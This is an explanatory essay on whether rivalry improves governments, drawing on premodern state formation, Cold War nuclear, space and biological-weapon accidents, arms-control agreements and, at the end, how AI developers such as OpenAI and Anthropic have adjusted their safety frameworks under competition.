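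Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, ask why China was usually united and Europe wasn't. In their model, a severe threat from one direction favours a single empire, because small states lack the resources to resist it alone. Threats from several directions favour several states, because a single capital is too far from some of the frontiers. China's main threat came from the steppe to the north, while early medieval Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies on different sides. China had a single ruler for 1,008 of the 1,800 years before 1800, while Europe had 114 independent states in 1300. Each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of Chinese unity in the long run.

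Outside pressure can end rivalry between states as well as sustain it. Levine and Modica found that strong outsiders make a single dominant power less likely, but Ko and colleagues think the effect depends on where the threat comes from.

China's unified empire taxed its people less than Europe's rival states, each of which paid for its own defence. In 1750, taxes per person came to about 6% of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27% in Europe. But when the empire failed, the whole country was affected. Ko and colleagues cite an estimate that China lost about 30 million people, a third of its population, around the time of the Mongol conquest. After the fall of Rome, the only population collapse that reached across Europe was the Black Death. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe.

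This is good evidence that many separate states survive disasters better than one large state does, but much weaker evidence that rivalry made any of them better governed. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong argued in 2011 that frequent wars did Europe great harm but also concentrated its manufacturing in towns, where producers relied more on machinery. In that account, growth was partly a side effect of the fighting and didn't require rulers to improve. The political scientist Scott Abramson challenges the military explanation of state size in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016). He finds that small states continued to thrive until late in the eighteenth century, and that urban growth explains the size of states better than changes in warfare do.

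India also fits the thesis poorly, because it had many rival states in the eighteenth century but no industrial revolution. With so few regions to compare, historians cannot easily separate the effect of fragmentation from those of religion, trade or geography.

### Why costly wars helped some states and ruined others

Europeans fought constantly in the Middle Ages without building strong central governments. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, think this changed after 1500 because war became more expensive. Cannon could knock down medieval walls, so rulers built thick new fortifications at great expense and kept trained armies all year.

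Suppose one ruler has a revenue of 100 and a neighbour has 40. A war would destroy a tenth of the total, and the winner would take the remaining 126. If money doesn't affect who wins, each has an even chance and expects 63. The poorer ruler then gains by attacking, and the richer one has raised revenue that a rival may take. But if money gives the richer ruler a 90% chance of winning, that ruler expects 113 from a war and the neighbour expects 13. In that case, a ruler who can build a tax system cheaply gains by doing so, but one who would first have to buy off or fight dozens of powerful nobles may reasonably give up.

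Gennaioli and Voth tested whether the side with more revenue tended to win, using 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650, it usually won, and it was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from about 55% to 63%.

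As money became more important, states' tax revenues diverged. Around 1500, the English crown collected about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages per person each year. By the 1780s, it collected 15.5 days. The Ottoman figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The table shows the chance that a state's tax revenue, relative to wages, fell from one half-century to the next.

| | Cohesive states | Divided states |
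|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0% | 12.5% |
| After 1650 | 12.5% | 33% |

Gennaioli and Voth counted a state as divided if it covered a large area, had a mixed population or had absorbed many earlier states. They found that before 1650, both cohesive and divided states fell behind others in raising taxes if their neighbours were often at war. After 1650, only divided states did, so danger alone evidently did not build strong governments.

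The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of battles suggests. The main analysis of taxes has 53 observations, only 19 of them from divided states, so one or two cases could change the percentages noticeably. Only 38 of the battles in the regressions took place before 1650, and after controlling for other factors, the difference between the two periods is well within the margin of error. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the patterns fit their theory, not trying to prove cause and effect. They also measure a state's strength by its tax revenue, most of which went to armies, so a government could score well while doing little else for its people.

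Poland-Lithuania is the clearest case of a state that rivalry failed to reform. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 but about 5% of England's in 1780. Its parliament of nobles required unanimity, and from 1652 a single member could break up a session and cancel its work. Olson's theory describes this kind of protected privilege. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to defend the Polish constitution because a paralysed Poland suited them. After the Poles abolished the veto in 1791, Russia invaded, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what was left of the country.

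### Whether states wear out

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries or so and then levelled off. This counts against the idea that rivalry kept individual states in good condition, because old states with neighbours should then have been no more fragile than young ones. An earlier study had found no effect of age, but it covered only 42 empires. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in two databases, of 324 and 291 states.

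Weak states tend to disappear early and leave sturdier ones behind, which should make the measured risk of disappearing fall with age. The risk rose despite this, which makes the rise more convincing and suggests that something was weakening states as they aged. The early loss of fragile states might also explain why the risk stopped rising after 200 years, since most of them had gone by then.

It is less clear what weakened these states. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people, but the lifespans alone are not enough to tell which of these was responsible. The end of a state could also mean anything from a change of ruling elite to the collapse of a whole society. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts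 and other shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. An invasion might work in the same way.

The study does not compare states that had dangerous neighbours with states that had none, though a simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* makes a similar comparison. About 30% of all the simulated states collapse from within, and stronger neighbours annex the rest. The very largest empires, which have few rivals able to invade them, all collapse from within. But the model assumes that growing populations and too few positions for the elite eventually bring down any farming state, so it cannot show that real empires decay because they lack rivals.

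Rivalry might still improve government by replacing worn-out states, as Hanson expects. *Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) follows European cities that passed from one state to another between 1000 and 1850. The cities lost many people at first but later grew more than they otherwise would have. States improved over time, and cities tended to end up under the better ones. Schönholzer reports in *The entrepreneurial state* that the average state with at least one city lasted less than a century.

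This is probably the best evidence that replacement worked, since it covers the states that disappeared as well as the ones that survived. However, its measure of good government is city population, and some of the growth may have come from people leaving other cities.

### Danger and scarcity in East Asia

A modern version of the argument concerns South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which grew rich within two generations under unusually capable governments. Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, argue that leaders there built such governments because they had no easier way to stay in power. They feared attack from abroad and unrest at home, and they had no oil or other major export whose revenue could buy support.

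Leaders who feared both invasion and revolt had to spend on defence and also provide benefits to ordinary people, which they did through rural development and schools. To afford both, they needed continued economic growth, and officials competent enough to plan for it and check whether the firms they helped were performing. Later, when other countries could make cheap goods too, cutting wages would have risked unrest, so the governments helped firms move into more sophisticated products. Leaders in Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines never faced all these pressures at once, and Doner and colleagues think this is why they built less capable governments.

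Seven countries are a small sample for a theory with three causes. Japan had left behind an administration, railways and schools in Korea and Taiwan, so their governments did not start from nothing. American aid paid for much of what both governments spent in the 1950s, which doesn't fit the claim of scarcity very well. Both did turn towards exports as the aid declined, however.

North Korea is harder for the theory to explain. Its leaders feared attack at least as much as South Korea's did and had little to export, yet in the 1990s they presided over a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A defender of the theory could answer that the regime had Soviet and Chinese help for decades and could crush discontent without offering people material benefits. That is a fair answer, but it implies that leaders' need for public support matters as much as the foreign threat.

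### Latin America's borrowed wars

Latin American states fought several wars in the nineteenth century, which mostly left them in debt. Miguel Angel Centeno, in *Blood and Debt* (2002), explains that governments paid for these wars with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money. They could put off fighting landowners over taxes, so they never built the offices needed to collect those taxes. The wars were also fewer and more limited than Europe's, and many of these states were too weak and divided at the start to make use of a crisis. Chile won valuable nitrate deposits from Peru and Bolivia in the 1880s and then relied on export taxes, which gave it less reason to tax its citizens.

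Centeno's account fits the model of Gennaioli and Voth, in which war strengthens only states that can centralise without great difficulty. It also resembles Hirschman's account of Nigerian railways, whose managers could ignore their rivals because the state covered the losses. In 2005, however, Cameron Thies found that Latin American states with lasting foreign rivals collected somewhat more tax. Steady rivalry may do more to build a tax system than a short war funded by loans.

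### Threats that led to repression

A frightened government can also turn on its own people. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet factory managers that their country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced ones and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. The government took grain from the countryside to pay for factories, and more than five million people died in the famine that followed. In 1937 and 1938 it executed close to 700,000 people, including many of its most experienced military officers, claiming that it was rooting out foreign agents. The Red Army then performed badly against the much smaller Finland and suffered enormous losses when Germany invaded in 1941.

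Yet the Soviet Union won that war, partly with weapons from the factories it had built brutally. If governments are judged by whether they survive their rivals, it was a success. The East Asian successes also involved violence. Taiwan's rulers killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947 and kept the island under martial law until 1987. Foreign danger gives rulers a reason to increase their power, and how they use that power seems to depend on whether anyone at home can resist them.

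### The missing states and the dead

Histories of state building have a *survivorship bias* because they draw their lessons from the states that lasted. Suppose invasion threatens 100 states, and 20 reform and survive while 80 disappear. A historian who studies only the survivors will find that every threatened state reformed, even though the threat destroyed four out of five. Historians have written far more about Britain and Prussia than about the hundreds of small states that larger ones absorbed. Tilly observed that fewer states generally came out of each large European war than had gone into it.

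The harm these wars did is also easy to overlook because many of those killed left no descendants to benefit from any improvement in government. According to Schönholzer, Europeans fought more than 1,000 wars after 1400. He mentions the astronomer William Gascoigne, who was killed at 32 in the English Civil War. The Thirty Years War alone killed more than five million people, most of them through hunger or disease. Europeans today may well live under better governments because of those wars, but that would have been little comfort to the people who lived through them. Nobody knows how much governments would have improved in a more peaceful Europe.

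### When one war could destroy everyone

War can select for capable governments only if there are survivors. Prussia could reform after Napoleon defeated it in 1806 because the state survived, and a conquered city could do better under a new ruler because most of its people were still alive. Nuclear weapons, which the superpowers built by the thousand during the Cold War, could prevent both kinds of recovery. If rivalry carries a 1% chance each year of a war that destroys all the competitors, the chance of at least one such war is about 63% over a century and 87% over two. Premodern states took roughly two centuries to reach their most fragile age, so selection among them was slow. With that yearly risk, such slow selection could easily end in disaster before it improved anything.

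Fear of conquest can improve governments faster than the elimination of weak states can, and it does not require any state to be defeated. South Korea and Taiwan built their institutions while foreign armies threatened them but did not conquer them. However, a threat frightens a government only if war is possible, so the danger that encourages reform also has to be kept from becoming a war.

The pressures that Jones and Mokyr describe are safer because they do not depend on war. A government is worse off when a merchant moves to escape high taxes or a writer moves to escape a censor. But a government can also respond by stopping people from leaving, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

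## Accidents and restraint in the nuclear, biological and space races

In a formal race model, a developer skips a precaution because a rival might otherwise finish first. Several deadly Cold War accidents look like this. Inquiries and archives often show that the people making the decisions were in a hurry, but it is harder to show that a rival was the reason, because a deadline can also come from a national holiday, a budget or an ambitious manager.

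### A reactor that had to make tritium

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for its atomic bombs. In each, fans blew air through a huge block of graphite that held the uranium fuel. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. Operators released this *Wigner energy* from time to time by warming the core.

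By 1957 Britain also wanted tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes bombs more powerful, and had no time to build a new reactor for it. Engineers loaded one of the Windscale reactors with flammable lithium-magnesium and trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel so that it ran hotter. Technical staff warned about both changes, but the work went ahead. The temperature sensors were still placed for the original design and missed the new hot spots. In October, operators heated the core to release Wigner energy and later found it on fire.

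The blogger RogerBW (2015), reviewing the official history in *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold*, attributes the Windscale fire mainly to the demand for tritium as fast as possible and the designers' ignorance of Wigner energy. The official inquiry, led by William Penney, paid more attention to the operators. His committee interviewed 37 people within days of the fire, and its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* concluded that staff had heated the core a second time too soon and too fast, with inadequate instruments. Penney also ran the laboratory that designed Britain's bombs, so he was not a neutral judge of whether the bomb programme was to blame.

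The United States and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs, so Britain was not in a close race with the Soviet Union. British ministers wanted the country to remain a leading power and regain access to American nuclear research. But the superpowers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests that might take effect before Britain had a working hydrogen bomb. The prospect of a ban made the rush worse, because a limit that starts on a known date gives anyone who is behind a reason to hurry.

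One precaution survived the rush because the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on it. Colleagues mocked his expensive chimney filters as a waste, but the filters caught about 95% of the radioactive dust. The authorities still had to destroy milk from 500 square kilometres of countryside. Estimates based on the amount of radiation suggest about 100 fatal cancers, though later health studies have not found an increase.

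Less than two weeks before the fire, a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works in the Urals. IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (2017) puts the number of people evacuated at 10,000. The link to the arms race is clearer at Mayak than at Windscale, because Stalin had ordered the works built at top speed to end the American monopoly on the bomb. But the explosion came eight years after the first Soviet bomb test, and it happened because the tank's cooling system had failed and nobody had repaired it.

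### The missile that could not wait

The Soviet Union developed the R-16 missile in response to the American Atlas. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), the work was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and the designer Mikhail Yangel wanted to launch it by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

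RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the accident from documents and witness accounts. Safety rules required everyone not needed for the launch to leave before fuelling began, but about 150 people stayed, and nobody felt able to order Nedelin to leave. The fuelled rocket leaked. An electrical fault then burst the membranes that kept the corrosive propellant out of the engine lines, so the rocket could stand for only two more days. There was no procedure for draining it, and draining would have made it unusable. When someone proposed draining it anyway, Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no such luxury in a nuclear war.

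Technicians made repairs overnight and ran several tests at once the next day to save time. One test left a sequencing switch in the wrong position. Somebody noticed and turned the switch back after the crew had connected the batteries, and as it moved, it fired the second-stage engine into the full fuel tank below. About 250 people were near the rocket, and Nedelin was sitting less than 20 metres from it. The official records imply 92 deaths, though Russian sources disagree on the number.

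The rivalry with the United States explains why the missile was urgent and probably why the Kremlin telephoned Nedelin that day to ask when it would fly, but the date was chosen for a holiday. Yangel was also competing with another Soviet designer, Sergei Korolev, for the country's missile programme. The official commission blamed overconfident managers and a flaw in the control system that earlier tests had missed. Another R-16 flew in February 1961, five months ahead of the original plan, so Nedelin could have started again with a new rocket and lost very little time.

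### Two spacecraft in 1967

On 27 January 1967, an Apollo spacecraft caught fire while three American astronauts were inside rehearsing a launch. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, and pressure from the fire held it shut.

The review board's findings, published by NASA as *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, list many failures. The cabin held a lot of flammable material close to vulnerable wiring, and no rescue team was standing by because nobody had classified the test as hazardous. *Moonport*, a history hosted by Apollo Explorer, quotes the board's view that a minor malfunction had probably started the fire.

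In a report in NASA's archive, a Senate committee concluded that the agency's safe use of pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft had led to "overconfidence and complacency" about using it in Apollo 1. An agency with no rival could have made the same mistake, though NASA's schedule was tight and President Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon before 1970, mainly to beat the Soviet Union.

The fire reduced the American lead for a while. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* notes that the Soviet Union had not launched a cosmonaut for two years, while NASA took most of the headlines. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had been tested three times without a crew. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on Russian archives, reports that one Soyuz could not orient itself and was lost on the way down, the launch of another ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad,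 and the third came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank to the bottom of a lake.

Soviet officials nevertheless decided to put a cosmonaut in the next one. Nine days before the launch, engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft they were preparing, according to The Space Review. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One solar panel stayed folded, the steering sensors failed, and controllers cancelled a planned meeting with the second spacecraft. Komarov got Soyuz 1 out of orbit the next day, but its parachutes failed and he died when it hit the ground.

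This looks like a typical race accident, and the rival's role is well documented. The Space Review attributes the risky launch mainly to the American lead, but also to the approach of May Day and managers' dislike of dissent. Vasily Mishin, who ran the design bureau, complained years later that officials had shouted "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers. But Mishin, who had his own reputation to protect, denied that the pressure had caused mistakes, arguing that no supervisor would have approved a system he doubted.

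RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* casts doubt on the popular story that the Kremlin forced reluctant cosmonauts to fly. According to Mishin's notes, Komarov himself urged a quick move to crewed flights. Most of the engineers who built Soyuz's systems agreed, and only one senior designer appears to have objected, because of the heat shield. Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the flight but had no strong grounds for opposing it. In the formal models, developers know how much safety they are giving up, but many of the people behind Soyuz 1 seem to have convinced themselves that the spacecraft was ready.

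Both countries then stopped crewed flights to make repairs, the Americans for about 20 months and the Soviets for 18. NASA replaced the hatch, removed flammable material and changed the cabin air used on the launch pad, and it still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. These precautions evidently delayed NASA much less than a second fire would have.

### Anthrax from a secret laboratory

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed infected meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of a military laboratory on one particular day.

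The best-known account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter from a machine that dried anthrax spores, and the next shift started the machine without replacing it. Alibek was not there and heard the story from colleagues. If the account is right, nobody had recorded the filter's removal in the logbook, and nothing suggests that the workers were hurrying to beat the Americans.

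The Americans had stopped competing ten years before the accident, when President Nixon ended their offensive programme in 1969. Both countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. Some of those involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have corrected this assumption or caught the Soviet Union. Secrecy also made the accident more deadly, because local doctors did not know what they were treating.

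### Bombs on alert

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two theories of dangerous organisations. One holds that they can be extremely safe if leaders put safety first, train people well, install backups and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. Nuclear weapons looked like a hard test for Perrow's theory because no American bomb had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

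Sagan found many close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm sounded there as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

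In the same crisis, technicians in Montana hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service and bypassed a safeguard that required a second control centre to agree to a launch. This is one of the clearest cases of a military dropping a precaution because of what its rival might do within days.

Backups could themselves be dangerous. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near Thule in Greenland to confirm that the early-warning radar there was still standing. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, it might have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, partly because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame them on individuals.

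The worst known near miss happened over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. A bomber leaked fuel and broke apart in the air, killing three of its crew and releasing two hydrogen bombs, each more than 100 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and completed most of the steps needed to explode. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the bombs' engineering, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. The switch had worked as intended, but Jones was concerned that an electrical short could easily have closed it.

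Rivalry with the Soviet Union led the US Air Force to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The Air Force ended these flights straight after the Thule crash, although the Cold War continued for another two decades. By the time of the crash, the United States had hundreds of missiles in protected silos and on submarines, so it could stop the flights without losing its ability to retaliate.

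### Disasters without a close race

Two disasters in 1986 involved similar mistakes, although nobody was racing a rival. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on an unusually cold January morning, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing seven people. The cold had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its boosters. The night before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had advised against launching below 12°C, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

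NASA had promised as many as 24 flights a year but managed only nine in 1985. It competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, but the main pressure came from its own promises to Congress. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later described how engineers saw damaged seals on earlier flights and gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. NASA had come to accept the oxygen in Apollo's cabin in much the same way.

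In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems and ran a reactor in an unstable state to finish a delayed electrical test during a planned shutdown. The reactor exploded when they tried to shut it down. Its control rods could briefly increase the power as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had known about this flaw since 1983, but nobody had told the operators how dangerous it was. The earlier race for plutonium influenced the reactor's design, but it did not drive the test, and no foreign competitor stood to gain from a delay.

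Spaceflight was dangerous with or without a race, and the flight records are too short to show how much the race added. Up to the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union flew 33 crewed missions, and one of them, Soyuz 1, was fatal. NASA later lost two of its 135 shuttle flights. The fatal share was 3% during the race and 1.5% for the shuttle, but the difference could easily be luck. Even at the shuttle's rate, 33 missions would have had about a 39% chance of including at least one fatal flight. The comparison is also rough because it leaves out the Apollo fire, which happened on the ground.

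### What rivals agreed to

Some of the most important safety measures of the Cold War date from its tensest years. In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without a code from higher command. Many officers disliked the locks because they might fail in a war. That December a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. This was in America's interest, since a Soviet missile launched by accident would have hit America. A state can have a reason to make its rival safer if the rival's accidents endanger it too.

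During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In August they joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had frightened people in many countries, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away.

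Underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests legal. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

Later agreements had a similar weakness. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but both then fitted more warheads to their missiles. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. Real cuts came with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which included detailed on-site inspections.

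These agreements are good evidence that bitter rivals can accept a common rule. They worked best where cheating was easy to see, as with tests in the atmosphere, which is also what Fudenberg and Koh's model of secret development predicts. Cheating was harder to see under the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke for years. However, the hotline and the test ban came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. An informal pause in testing had already collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests and set off the largest bomb in history.

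### Racing against an imagined rival

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had just discovered fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But by the summer of 1942, when the United States was about to start spending enormous sums on its project, German officials had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they gave the work only modest funding.

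A race can continue after one side learns that its rival is far behind, if people have found other reasons to keep going. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, and is usually described as the only scientist to do so on grounds of conscience. The others kept working. The United States was still at war with Japan and had spent close to $2 billion on the project, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

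In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a *missile gap* that favoured the Soviet Union. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets in fact had even fewer, and the United States was ahead.

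Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the autumn of 1960, while Nedelin's crew was hurrying to launch the R-16. Both countries thought they were behind, but only the Soviet Union was. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength, so rent-seeking probably helped the American mistake persist. Even after learning the truth, Kennedy's government went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

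### What the rivalry built

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year, the United States had responded by creating NASA to run civilian spaceflight and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund speculative military research. By 1966 NASA was receiving more than 4% of federal spending, and some 400,000 people were working on Apollo. Congress probably would not have paid for this without a Soviet programme to beat, and it lost interest after the United States won the race. NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon landings in 1970, and by 1975 its share of the budget had fallen to about 1%.

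ARPA's most famous success was the ARPANET, which made its first connection in 1969 and later developed into the internet. ARPA received its money because of rivalry, but its managers were not racing anyone to build a network, and they could give researchers years of freedom. These conditions were closer to the calm that follows a shock in Olson's theory than to constant pressure.

The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry but did not build a comparable network. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes how the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed one in the early 1960s. Ministries blocked it for years to protect their own authority. The rivalry gave both governments a reason to act, but it did not make the Soviet ministries cooperate.

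### Whether arms races lead to war

A military race can lead to war as well as accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why a state that fears its rival is about to overtake it may be quick to attack in a crisis. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace tried to measure the danger of war by checking whether an arms race had come before each of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with a different definition of an arms race.

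| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Wallace and Diehl got different results largely because of how they counted. Wallace divided the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of countries, so those two wars supplied most of the cases. Diehl counted each world war as far fewer events, and counted an arms race only if both sides were building up their forces quickly. That left only 12 arms races, so one more ending in war would have raised Diehl's figure from 25% to 33%.

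Later studies mostly found that disputes that followed an arms build-up on both sides were more likely to become wars. Susan Sample found this pattern before 1945 but no clear sign of it among the major powers afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons had made them more cautious. None of these studies can easily separate cause from effect. Governments that expect a war buy weapons, so arms races would come before wars even if they did nothing to cause them.

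The Cold War is the most important case of rivalry over a dangerous technology, but it is a single case. It lasted 42 years from the first Soviet atomic test to the end of the Soviet Union. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% in each of those years, the world would still have had a 43% chance of avoiding one. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the rivalry was safe, since it rules out only a very high yearly risk.

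Lists of accidents have the opposite bias, because they leave out risky decisions that turned out well. In December 1968 NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on the first Saturn V rocket to carry a crew, partly because American intelligence thought the Soviets might get there first. On the Saturn V's previous flight, which had no crew, two engines had shut down early and a third had failed to restart. NASA had fixed the faults but had not tested the fixes in flight. Apollo 8 returned safely, and people remember it for its photograph of the Earth rather than for the risk NASA took.

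## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Historians of the Cold War can read diaries, memos and inquiry reports to find out why people took risks. AI companies keep most such records private, so the evidence about them comes mainly from their published policies, leaks to journalists and outside ratings. Some of this evidence shows companies lowering their safety standards as competition grew, and some shows companies raising theirs.

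Most frontier developers publish a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mostly of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft and misuse.

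### Shorter tests and looser rules at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes got less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had become less thorough.

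GPT-4 was a bigger step than most later releases, so some of those may not have needed six months of testing. OpenAI also told the newspaper that automation had made its tests faster. The report is therefore good evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence that the released models were more dangerous.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that other companies had published such reports months after a release or not at all. Customers then start using a model before they can read about its safety tests, which makes its safety even harder for them to judge than usual.

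OpenAI also revised its framework that April. The old version allowed a model's release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The new version allows the release of a high-risk model with adequate safeguards, a limited change because the old limit already took safeguards into account. Under a new clause, which is more relevant to competition, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it adds little to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "more protective".

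Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and three developers keep theirs at 8 until a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that its own change added little to the existing danger, though the three changes together might add a lot. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful check, since others would at least see the decline begin.

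Competition does not explain every change in OpenAI's framework. The company stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, which several critics called a mistake. But an outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn that such tests are hard to do before release. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI also made testing for disinformation optional, even though its drafters were not selling a product.

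### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a stronger promise, that "we will pause training" if a model became dangerous enough to need better protection against theft before that protection was ready. But a footnote weakened the policy by adding that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the danger would be small. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version.

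In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards the company thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

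This is the clearest case of a frontier developer citing competition as its reason for weakening a promise. Yet Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in response to competitive pressure before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

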